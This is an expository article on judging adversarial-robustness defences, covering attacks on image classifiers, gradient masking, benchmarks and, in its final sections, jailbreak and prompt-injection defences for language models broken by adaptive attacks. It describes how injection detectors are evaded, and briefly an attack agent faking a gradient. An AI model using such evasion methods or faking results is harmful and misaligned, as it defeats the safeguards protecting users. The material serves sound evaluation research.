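# How to evaluate defences against adversarial attacks beyond accuracy under attack

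## Adversarial attacks, defences and how accuracy under attack is measured

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs to make it fail. An adversarial example is an input altered in this way, within stated limits, that the model gets wrong. In the classic case, an attacker changes each pixel in a photograph of a cat by an amount too small for a person to notice, and an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes) labels it a truck. Researchers usually judge a defence by accuracy under attack, which is the share of the defended model's answers that are still right when they attack it.

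The public leaderboard RobustBench includes an ordinary, undefended network that correctly labels 94.78% of the unaltered test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Under attack, its accuracy on those images falls to 0.0%.

### Threat models and budgets

A claim of robustness means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, may change and wants. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (Jung and Szyller, 2026) uses a typical one. The attacker knows the network's design, its weights and the defence, and may make a small change to the input, but cannot alter the training data or the weights. An attacker with this knowledge is called white-box, while a black-box attacker sees only the model's outputs.

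The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that the threat model allows. The size of a change is usually measured with one of two norms, L-infinity or L2. Suppose an image has four pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and an attacker changes their brightness by 0.03, −0.01, 0 and 0.02. The L-infinity norm is the largest of these changes, ignoring sign, here 0.03. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares, which is √(0.0009 + 0.0001 + 0 + 0.0004), or about 0.037.

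A score under one norm does not carry over to the other, because each budget allows changes that the other rules out. For CIFAR-10 the usual budgets are 8/255 in L-infinity (eight steps on the 0-to-255 scale in which computers store colour) and 0.5 in L2. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing all of them by 8/255 produces an L2 change of 1.74, well over the L2 budget, while changing a single number by 0.5 stays within the L2 budget but is about sixteen times the L-infinity budget.

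Evaluators keep ε small so that the correct label stays the same. If ε were above 0.5 per pixel, an attacker could turn every picture into the same uniform grey, and no classifier could tell them apart. However, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *RobustBench* that resistance to small norm-bounded changes is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, since a real attacker might rotate the picture or shift its colours instead.

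### One step and many steps

Training a network means lowering its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. An attacker wants to raise it. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image gives, for every pixel, the direction in which a slight change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy introduced in 2014, keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the whole budget:

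$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here x is the image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and L the loss. If the gradient at three pixels is 2.0, −0.3 and 0.01, and ε is 0.03, the pixel values change by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03.

The trouble with a single step is that the gradient describes the loss only near the starting point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

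$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size and S is the set of permitted changes. The projection Π moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can restart it from many such points.

In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) ran one-step FGSM and iterated PGD on a small handwritten-digit classifier with 98.63% clean accuracy. At ε = 0.02, accuracy fell to 97.67% under FGSM and 97.58% under PGD. At ε = 0.15, it fell to 60.20% under FGSM and 32.47% under PGD. This widening gap is what one would expect if FGSM's straight-line approximation holds for tiny changes but breaks down for larger ones.

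### Training against the attack, or proving it harmless

The most durable family of defences puts the attack inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the permitted change δ to each training image that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. In practice PGD approximates the inner maximum, and the quality of the approximation matters. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on FGSM images with a large budget, the networks overfitted to those images and had no resistance to PGD.

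Their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 87.3%, against 95.2% for a network trained normally. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty steps. The network and ε were the same in all three tests, so the results differ only because of the attacker's effort.

A certified defence gives a mathematical guarantee that, for a particular input, no change within the budget alters the model's answer. Interval bound propagation passes a range of possible pixel values through the network and checks that the correct class scores highest across the whole range of outputs. Randomised smoothing takes the model's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input, and its guarantee holds with high probability. Jung and Szyller point out that a single counterexample inside the guaranteed region contradicts a certificate, but not a claim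 of 60% accuracy under attack, which already allows for failures.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

A classifier's true robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it gets right under every change allowed by a given budget. Nobody can try every change to an image made up of 3,072 numbers, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer (roughly, the running time of every known method can grow too fast to be practical on large problems). Evaluators therefore run an attack and count the images that the classifier still gets right.

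Suppose a model correctly labels 90 of 100 test images before any attack. The other ten count as failures from the start. A one-step attack makes the model mislabel 30 of the 90. An iterated attack makes it mislabel 45, including 26 of those 30. Together, the two attacks make it mislabel 49 of the 90.

| Attack | Images broken | Robust accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 30 | 60% | 33% |
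| Iterated | 45 | 45% | 50% |
| Either of the two | 49 | 41% | 54% |

The last two columns have different denominators. Robust accuracy is a share of all 100 images, while the attack success rate, as image researchers commonly define it, is a share of the 90 that the model got right before the attack.

An evaluator with only the one-step attack would have published 60%. The weaker attack is still worth running after the stronger one, because it breaks four images that the stronger one missed. Other attacks might lower the figure below 41%. Anyone can confirm a successful attack by feeding the altered image to the model, but a failed attack shows only that this search, with these settings, found nothing. Accuracy under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If a third attack breaks six more images, the figure drops to 35%, although the model has not changed.

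Certificates give a lower bound on true robust accuracy. If attacks left 35 of 100 images correctly classified and a prover could guarantee 20 of them, true robust accuracy on those images would be between 20% and 35%. The gap is often wide, but for one network on the leaderboard it is only 0.4 percentage points, with 32.24% robust accuracy proven and 32.64% accuracy under attack. This narrow gap comes with a clean accuracy of just 44.73%.

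### AutoAttack and RobustBench

If accuracy under attack depends on the attacker's effort, researchers who test their own defences can unintentionally overrate them by choosing a poor step size or stopping the attack early. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size and maximise different loss functions. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, makes random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds, as in the bottom row of the table above.

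Pooling the four attacks lowers the measured accuracy. On Bilateral Adversarial Training, a 2019 defence, the best single attack reduced accuracy to 31.19% and the four together reduced it to 29.35%, while the original paper had reported 58.6%. Croce and Hein tested 49 models and measured lower accuracy than the original paper had reported for all but one, with a gap of more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. The drop was much smaller for PGD-based adversarial training. The CIFAR-10 model released by Mądry's group fell from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%.

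RobustBench publishes a ranking of defences based on this battery of attacks. It fixes the datasets and the budgets (for ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, the L-infinity budget is 4/255), and its maintainers rerun each evaluation. To be eligible, a model must have generally non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. Croce and colleagues argue that defences outside these limits often only make gradient-based attacks harder to run, and that no standard test handles them reliably. The standard battery is still too weak for some eligible models, so the leaderboard has a second column for the lowest accuracy that any attack has produced, including adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence.

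In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 under L-infinity attacks was a network from a 2024 study of scaling laws. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack, up from the earlier 44.04%. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the leading model reached 42.66% under attack. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 defended models in the main CIFAR-10 ranking, none of them newer than 2024. Bunzel also found that the ten most robust of these models average 93.65% on clean images, nearly six points below the best undefended classifier.

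The runner-up, MeanSparse, shows why accuracy under a given attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. It adds an operation to the leading network that suppresses small variations in the network's internal signals. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 75.28%, which would put it first, and Bunzel, going by the AutoAttack column, calls it the most robust model. A PGD attack that substitutes a usable gradient for the added operation lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, below that of the leading network. This doesn't show that the operation does harm, because both networks' figures are upper bounds and the plain network may not have faced an attack fitted to it so closely. Another entry, which adds a stability mechanism to an older robust network, fell further, from 71.28% to 64.20%, when evaluators included adversarial images made on the older network.

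### Language models, and what goes on inside

Language models don't choose from a short list of classes, and attacks on them take other forms. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. It may be a role-play, a disguised wording, or a string of odd characters that a search procedure found. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model handles for a user, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them instead of the user's.

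The usual score is again the attack success rate, here the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. Measuring it requires judging each answer, which evaluators may do by hand, with a list of refusal phrases or with another model. The rate also depends on whether they count attempts or requests. If an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 forbidden requests, and 60 attempts succeed, spread over 30 requests, the rate is 6% per attempt but 30% per request.

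Text also has no obvious ε, because changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning while a long paraphrase can preserve it. Hummel and colleagues avoided choosing an ε by applying a fixed series of edits to spam messages: replacing the letter o with a zero, inserting stray spaces and adding a polite closing phrase. Their spam filter caught every message. But they did not let the attacker search for edits that work, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter would do against an attacker who does.

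All the scores so far depend on a model's final output. A network computes that output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The numbers an input produces at a layer are called activations, and together they form the input's representation at that layer. In the digit classifier of Hummel and colleagues, the last hidden layer has 128 units, so it represents each image as a point in a 128-dimensional space, which the final layer converts into ten class scores. A language model typically has a representation at every layer for each token, or piece of text. When an attacker changes an input, its representations move, and they can move a long way without changing the model's answer.

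### What a single score leaves open

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Frontiers* that high accuracy under attack can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that a standard AutoAttack evaluation cannot distinguish the two. Running the attack for more steps may not settle the question either, because some defences cause gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to the attacker even though adversarial examples still exist.

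Scoring an attack's success correctly is almost mechanical when the label is fixed and the classifier is deterministic. Jailbreaks are harder to score because a model may open with a refusal and then supply what the attacker asked for, or agree and then supply nonsense. The success rate therefore depends on how the judge scores such responses.

Accuracy under attack doesn't measure how close the surviving inputs came to failing. If 70 of 100 images survive an attack with a budget of 8/255, all 70 count the same, even though the smallest change that fools the model may be 9/255 for one and 30/255 for another. An attacker with a slightly larger budget would fool the model on the first image but not the second.

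## Image defences that scored well because the attack was weak

Between 2018 and 2024, several research groups attacked published image defences again within the same budget, and in many cases cut their accuracy from around 50% to almost nothing. The networks had not changed, so the original attacks must have been weak. Some had relied on gradients that did not help them find adversarial examples, a problem called gradient masking. Others had stopped too early or optimised the wrong objective.

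### How gradient masking stops PGD

PGD works only if the gradient points towards changes that raise the loss. A defence can ruin the gradient without making the network any better at classifying altered images. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens: the gradient can be shattered, random, or vanishing or exploding. The paper uses the term "obfuscated" for gradients when the damage follows directly from the defence's design.

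A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, often because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, with a one for every threshold the brightness exceeds. With ten levels, brightnesses of 0.66 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. The code stays the same between thresholds, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the usual budget of 8/255 (about 0.031) allows an attacker to raise the pixel from 0.68 to 0.71, which crosses the threshold at 0.7 and changes the code to 1111111000. Enough such changes can still make the network give a wrong answer.

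The designers of thermometer encoding knew that ordinary PGD couldn't handle the codes, so they built an attack that could. Their network kept 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under it. Athalye and colleagues used a different method, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It runs the image through the real defence to get the network's output, but when it computes the gradient it substitutes a smooth function for the troublesome step. If the defence is a clean-up step g that returns almost the same image it received, the attacker can simply pretend that g does nothing:

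$$\nabla_x f(g(x))\big|_{x=\hat{x}} \approx \nabla_x f(x)\big|_{x=g(\hat{x})}$$

Here f is the classifier and x̂ is the current image. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack needs more steps, but over many steps the errors matter little. Against thermometer encoding, BPDA reduced accuracy to 0%.

Random gradients come from defences that roll dice. One resizes each image to a randomly chosen size and pads it with a randomly placed border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one size and position shows the attacker how to fool the network in that arrangement, but the next time the network runs, the arrangement is different. The remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages the gradient over many random draws t:

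$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[f(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_x f(t(x))\big] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x f(t_i(x))$$

The designers of the resizing defence tried an attack on a small set of fixed arrangements, which left 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed a broader attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted an attack as successful only if the altered image fooled the network ten times out of ten.

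Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence performs a long chain of computations. The gradient is a product with one factor for each stage. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, it shrinks by a factor of about 10³⁰, and if each multiplies it by 1.5, it grows by a factor of about 10¹⁷. PixelDefend has this problem because it uses a generative model to rebuild the image, pixel by pixel, to look more like an ordinary photograph. Its designers thought it impractical to attack the whole pipeline and claimed 46% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to bypass the chain and reduced the accuracy to 9%.

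They also describe a way round defences that repeatedly adjust an image until it looks natural. The attacker writes the image as x = h(z), with h chosen so that g(h(z)) = h(z), which limits the search to images that the defence g leaves unchanged. The attacker then needs only the gradient of h, which is easy to compute, and not that of g.

### The ICLR 2018 defences

These examples all come from one survey, in which Athalye and colleagues examined nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical guarantee. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks overcame six of these completely and the seventh, Defense-GAN, partially. Defense-GAN uses a generative model to clean up handwritten digits, and it kept 55% accuracy under attack.

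The other two papers used adversarial training, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the accuracy either claimed. Mądry and colleagues' network still scored 47% at a budget of 0.031. These results were the first good evidence that a defence's claimed accuracy could hold up under attacks its designers had not anticipated, provided the defence left the gradients usable.

Combining adversarial training with a masking defence could make a model less robust than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80%, but Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, while adversarial training alone achieved roughly 50%. The masking probably also weakened the attack that produced the training images, so the network trained on images that were too easy.

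### Thirteen defences that had already faced adaptive attacks

By 2020, most designers had taken the advice to attack their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported that almost no defences were evaluated with adaptive attacks in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences to illustrate different ideas, and overcame all of them. The designers of twelve of these defences replied and confirmed the results.

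The table lists six of these defences, all tested on CIFAR-10 with L-infinity attacks. The attack budget was 0.01 for ensemble diversity and 8/255, or very close to it, for the other five.

| Defence | Original accuracy | Re-measured | Weakness of the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | Gradients valid only over tiny distances |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | under 5% | Numerically unstable gradients |
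| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Too few steps, and too small |
| ME-Net, without adversarial training | 35% | 15% | No averaging over the randomness |
| Mixup inference | about 57% | 43.9% | Averaged failed attacks instead of gradients |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | Loss did not match the attacker's goal |

k-Winners Take All masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps only the largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so a minute change to the image can alter which activations survive and make the loss jump. The gradient describes the flat stretch between two jumps and nothing beyond it. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly perturbed copies of the image, which gave them the overall slope at the scale of the budget.

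Ensemble diversity, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong answers, scored well because the original attack hadn't run for long enough. The defence caused little or no gradient masking. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Raising the number of steps from 10 to 50 then cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Three attempts per image lowered it to 7%. For the remaining images, Tramèr and colleagues switched to an attack that starts from a heavily altered, misclassified picture and works back towards the original. Repeating this attack several times reduced accuracy to 0%.

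The original attack on asymmetrical adversarial training had the wrong objective. One version of this defence has a detector for each class and chooses the class whose detector scores highest. The attack maximised the highest score among the wrong classes, without accounting for the score of the correct class. Suppose the "cat" detector gives a picture of a cat 5 and the "dog" detector gives it 3. An attack that adds 4 to both raises its objective from 3 to 7, but the defence still chooses "cat" because its score is now 9. Even a perfect optimiser could therefore fail to change the classification. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn and maximised its lead over the others, which cut accuracy from 55% to 37%.

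Several of the thirteen defences try to detect adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly. One adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the class scores shift suspiciously. Its designers claimed it detected 71.4% of attacks, but they had tested it on standard attacks, which tend to produce images that the classifier is either unusually sure about or barely gets wrong. Tramèr and colleagues altered the attacked image until its class scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. The detector caught 17% of these images, and none when the attack also averaged over the noise.

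Another detection defence was tested with a weak implementation of PGD. The implementation left out the sign operation, so the size of each step depended on the size of the gradient, which can be 0.00001 or less when a network is confident. The defence's designers later said the omission was intentional. Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% without the detector flagging any images.

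They needed no new attack techniques for any of this. They argue that designers too often reused an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier defence, without working out what would beat their own. They also argue that, for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it but is still not robust. This also applies to fixed sets of attacks such as AutoAttack. It was run on four of the same defences, and against two of them it only partly succeeded where the hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

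### Ensemble everything everywhere

Four years later, a defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan looked like an exception. *Ensemble everything everywhere* makes copies of an image at several resolutions, adds random noise, and feeds the stack to a network. Classifiers attached to different layers each score every class. An operation called CrossMax then adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, and takes the third-highest score for each class.

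The defence had more in its favour than most. It had high clean accuracy, needed no adversarial training, and did well under AutoAttack. An attack with no limit on perturbation size, starting from a blank image and targeting the class "cat", produced cat-like features. This happens with adversarially trained networks but seldom with undefended ones, which suggested that the gradients were meaningful.

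In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its official code. They attacked 100 test images from each dataset at a perturbation budget of 8/255, adding one improvement to the attack at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
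| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| + images made on a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| + gradients averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| + more steps, more averaging, another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of this and a second adaptive attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax. CrossMax selects one layer's score for each class, so the gradient passes through only a few layers, and a small change to the image can change which layers those are. Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a plain average, built adversarial images against that version, and found that the images also fooled the real defence.

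The cat-like pictures were misleading. Robust networks usually have gradients that make sense to people, but such gradients don't guarantee robustness. ME-Net, one of the thirteen defences from 2020, was an earlier example of a defence that had these gradients without being robust.

Zhang and colleagues could not attack the models for which Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported their best results, which were larger and also adversarially trained, because those models were not released. The first version of the re-evaluation was also wrong because of a bug that Fort found. That version ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous attack's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could grow to as much as ten times the limit. In the corrected version, the PGD attack saves its final images to disk and a separate program checks them against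 the original images and the defence.

Adversarial training and certified defences remain the main approaches that have withstood adaptive attacks. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that both have serious drawbacks. Adversarial training scales poorly to large models and doesn't protect against types of change outside its threat model. Randomised smoothing, a certified defence, typically offers guarantees that are too narrow to cover every change a person would fail to notice.

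### Testing the attack instead of the defence

After so many failures, researchers began to look for ways to tell whether an attack was working properly. Athalye and colleagues list five results that should arouse suspicion:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- Random changes to the image find errors that PGD misses.
- A much larger budget does not help the attacker.
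- An attack with no budget at all still fails on some images.

These signs appeared in papers whose authors had not recognised them. In the paper on thermometer encoding, the white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial images made on a different network lowered it to 67%. The designers of the error-correcting codes published a graph of accuracy against budget and argued that its downward slope ruled out gradient masking. But accuracy was still nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every picture the same grey, so the attack had failed.

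*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Nicholas Carlini, Anish Athalye and colleagues, set out a checklist for evaluations, with standard checks such as plotting accuracy against the perturbation budget and confirming that extra steps and restarts make little difference. The paper stresses that the default settings of existing attacks, which researchers tuned on earlier defences, may be wrong for a new one. An evaluator should therefore ask why this particular defence might make an attack fail, and change the attack accordingly.

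Such checks are easy to run and catch careless mistakes. Tramèr and colleagues applied two of them to their own attack on asymmetrical adversarial training. Doubling the steps to 200 and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point, which made them more confident that 37% was close to the defence's true accuracy under attack.

Passing the checks proves much less than failing them. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had started to treat the absence of the five warning signs as proof that a defence did not mask its gradients. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network and concluded that the five signs do not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had already said when they proposed the signs.

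In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and Sotgiu (2021) examined gradient-based attacks as they run and classified the ways they can go wrong, including two previously undescribed failures that affected many popular implementations. They devised six indicators that detect these failures automatically, so evaluators don't have to spot them by eye, and a procedure for applying the matching fixes. They tested these on more than 15 models in three application areas. The indicators cover only gradient-based attacks, so even if they find no failures, another kind of attack could still succeed.

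The binarisation test, which Roland Zimmermann and colleagues published in 2022, tests an attack on a problem with a known answer. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the evaluator replaces the final layer of the defended network with a new one trained to sort images into two arbitrary classes. The new layer is designed so that every test image has a neighbour within the perturbation budget that belongs to the other class but is hard to find by random guessing. The evaluator then runs the attack from the original evaluation. Every image has an adversarial example by construction, so any failure to find one is due to the attack.

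The original attack on Ensemble everything everywhere passed only 60% of these tests. Running them before publication would have shown that the reported accuracy was unreliable, even without a better attack.

The correct accuracy can't be calculated from the test. An attack that misses 40% of planted examples might miss a larger or smaller share of the real ones, because the original final layer divides up the images differently. Because the test replaces part of the network, it also can't reliably detect faults in that part. The unstable gradients of the error-correcting codes, for instance, came from operations applied to the networks' final outputs. A perfect score means that the attack can work through the earlier layers, which is necessary but not sufficient for a sound evaluation.

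### Automating the search for better attacks

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) presented a tool, Adaptive AutoAttack, that partly automates them. Given a new defence, it searches through combinations of components from earlier hand-made attacks, so people still have to supply the underlying ideas. On 24 defences it did at least about as well as AutoAttack, and for ten of them it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples.

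Language models might do more, since they can read a defence's code. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* with 51 implementations of published image defences. They found these by filtering hundreds of thousands of papers and trying to run the code, then added 24 simplified defences from a course. An agent (a language model that can run programs and act on the results) has to produce altered versions of 1,000 images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on clean ones.

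The agent works in four stages, in which it gets the defence running, makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and then extends that attack to PGD. With Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it completed the first stage for 31 of the 51 published defences, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the fourth for 11. It therefore broke about 21% of the 51 defences.

Gradient masking was a major obstacle. In one case the model handled a non-differentiable step by making up a gradient, the sum of the image's pixels. The software accepted this, but it gave no useful direction. When a gradient existed but didn't help the attack, the model never found the right fix. Other failures had nothing to do with robustness. None of the models tested could break any of the 16 defences written for an early version of the TensorFlow library, mostly because the models kept calling functions that version didn't have.

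The scores rose within months. In the July version of Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the published defences and 79% of the student exercises, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. The gap between the two sets suggests that tidy examples are a poor basis for judging an automated evaluator. A break in this benchmark also doesn't prove that a defence is weak, because the team may have run some defences with poor settings.

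These results are for models from 2025 and probably understate what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents built on newer models received a library of existing attacks on language models, a fixed computing budget and the instruction to invent something better. Without human intervention, they produced algorithms that outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods. They did much worse without the library, so they, too, relied largely on building on known ideas. That may be enough to break image defences, since Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen with techniques already in the literature.

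*AUTO-ART*, by the independent researcher Abhijit Talluri (2026), describes an open-source framework that runs two quick checks on a model before any computationally intensive attack. One estimates robustness from how well the network separates the classes internally, and is about thirty times faster than a full attack. The other looks for gradient masking by testing whether an attack has reached a point where following the gradient no longer increases the loss. The framework then chooses among more than 50 attacks and reports both the worst and the average result across several norms. On leading CIFAR-10 models, the worst and average results differed by 23.5 percentage points.

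Talluri reports that the screening was right about gradient masking in 92% of the configurations it flagged. That figure doesn't measure how many masked models the screening misses, which matters more to someone deciding whether to trust a score. Talluri also reports that the quick robustness estimate ranks models much as AutoAttack does, with a Kendall correlation of at least 0.81, which means the two agree on the order of at least nine in ten pairs of models. But the estimate may also reproduce AutoAttack's mistakes, such as the 61.8% it gave Ensemble everything everywhere.

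Talluri's review describes two more cases that a screening tool would need to catch. TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings, so even a family of defences with a good record needs checking. Purification with diffusion models, which add noise to an image and then remove it, seemed robust until researchers computed the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly. Masked gradients can also inflate estimates of how far an image lies from the decision boundary, because many of those estimates come from gradient-based searches.

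### Does the result depend on who runs the attack?

Defenders of fixed test batteries reasonably object that if a defence's score depends on how clever and persistent the attacker was, two defences attacked by different teams can't be compared, and a designer can't know in advance what standard to meet. Past evaluations support this objection. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that the best attack on most image defences was code a person wrote for the purpose. Most designers of the thirteen defences from 2020 had tried adaptive attacks but got them wrong. Even the experts who re-evaluated *Ensemble everything everywhere* made a serious mistake at first.

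The complaint is strongest for rankings, because a leaderboard needs a test that everyone can run in the same way. If one defence falls to 40% accuracy after an afternoon of work on the attack and another falls to 30% after a month, nobody can tell which is more robust.

This argument is much weaker as a defence of the scores themselves. A skilled attacker can lower a defence's score only by producing a successful attack, which anyone can check. The binarisation test also reduces the dependence on skill, because it sets a minimum standard that an attack must meet regardless of the evaluator's reputation.

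Testing every defence with the same fixed set of attacks does not remove the problem of unequal effort, because those attacks are better suited to some defences than to others. On CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, AutoAttack leaves the older network from Mądry's group with 44.04% accuracy and Ensemble everything everywhere with 61.8%. A designer comparing these scores would have picked the second, but its accuracy falls to 10.9% under an attack adapted to its design.

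## Language-model defences tested on fixed prompts and on attackers that adapt

Language-model defences often face an easier test than the image defences that later failed. PGD computes new changes for each network it attacks, whereas designers of language-model defences often count how many jailbreaks or prompt injections from a published list succeed. People wrote those prompts before the defence existed and aimed them at other models. *The Attacker Moves Second*, a 2026 USENIX Security paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, tested twelve defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of the twelve had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

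### Why a fixed list of prompts misleads

An attack that works on one model often fails on another, so a list of attacks collected on older models can make a new model look safe. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) saved the inputs from 62 successful attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and replayed them on all three models. The inputs worked again in 67.2% of trials on the original model, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two. The source model also matters. Inputs from successful attacks on GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, while those from Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in 6 of 114.

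A defence can also depend on the list's wording. PIGuard is a small classifier that looks for injected instructions in the material an agent reads. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) set it to delete suspicious sentences and gave it a simulated bill containing a benchmark's standard injection. It deleted almost all of the injected text, but then let through a version in which no sentence read like an instruction, and the agent paid the attacker.

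An attack's success rate is sometimes low for reasons unrelated to the defence. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, gives an agent everyday tasks such as managing email or booking travel, and plants the attacker's text in the material the agent reads. In the tests for *The Attacker Moves Second*, the benchmark's standard injection never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence installed, so a defence that did nothing would have scored perfectly on that model. An attack that adapted to the undefended model succeeded in 75% of cases.

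### Twelve defences and four kinds of search

Three of the twelve defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO adds a passage optimised to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor are separate detectors that scan text for attacks.

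Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows, and flags the text if the model doesn't repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction for that action probably came from the untrusted text.

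All the attacks follow the same loop: propose some text, score the result, keep the best attempts and build on them. The team ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient search uses the model's gradients to choose which tokens to replace. It is unreliable because text can't change by tiny amounts, and the team used it only against RPO.
- Reinforcement learning trains an attacker model by rewarding the attempts that score well. The attacker makes five attempts per session and sees the defended system's response to each.
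- Random search has one language model rewrite a sample of earlier attempts and another grade the results from 1 to 10. It can query the defended system up to 800 times.
- In a competition with $20,000 in prizes, more than 500 people tried to beat 40 challenges by hand.

Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded in 98% of cases against RPO and in every case tested against Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Data Sentinel. Data Sentinel's designers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. MetaSecAlign's designers had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, where random search reached 96%. The table compares AgentDojo's standard injection with random search for the other seven defences.

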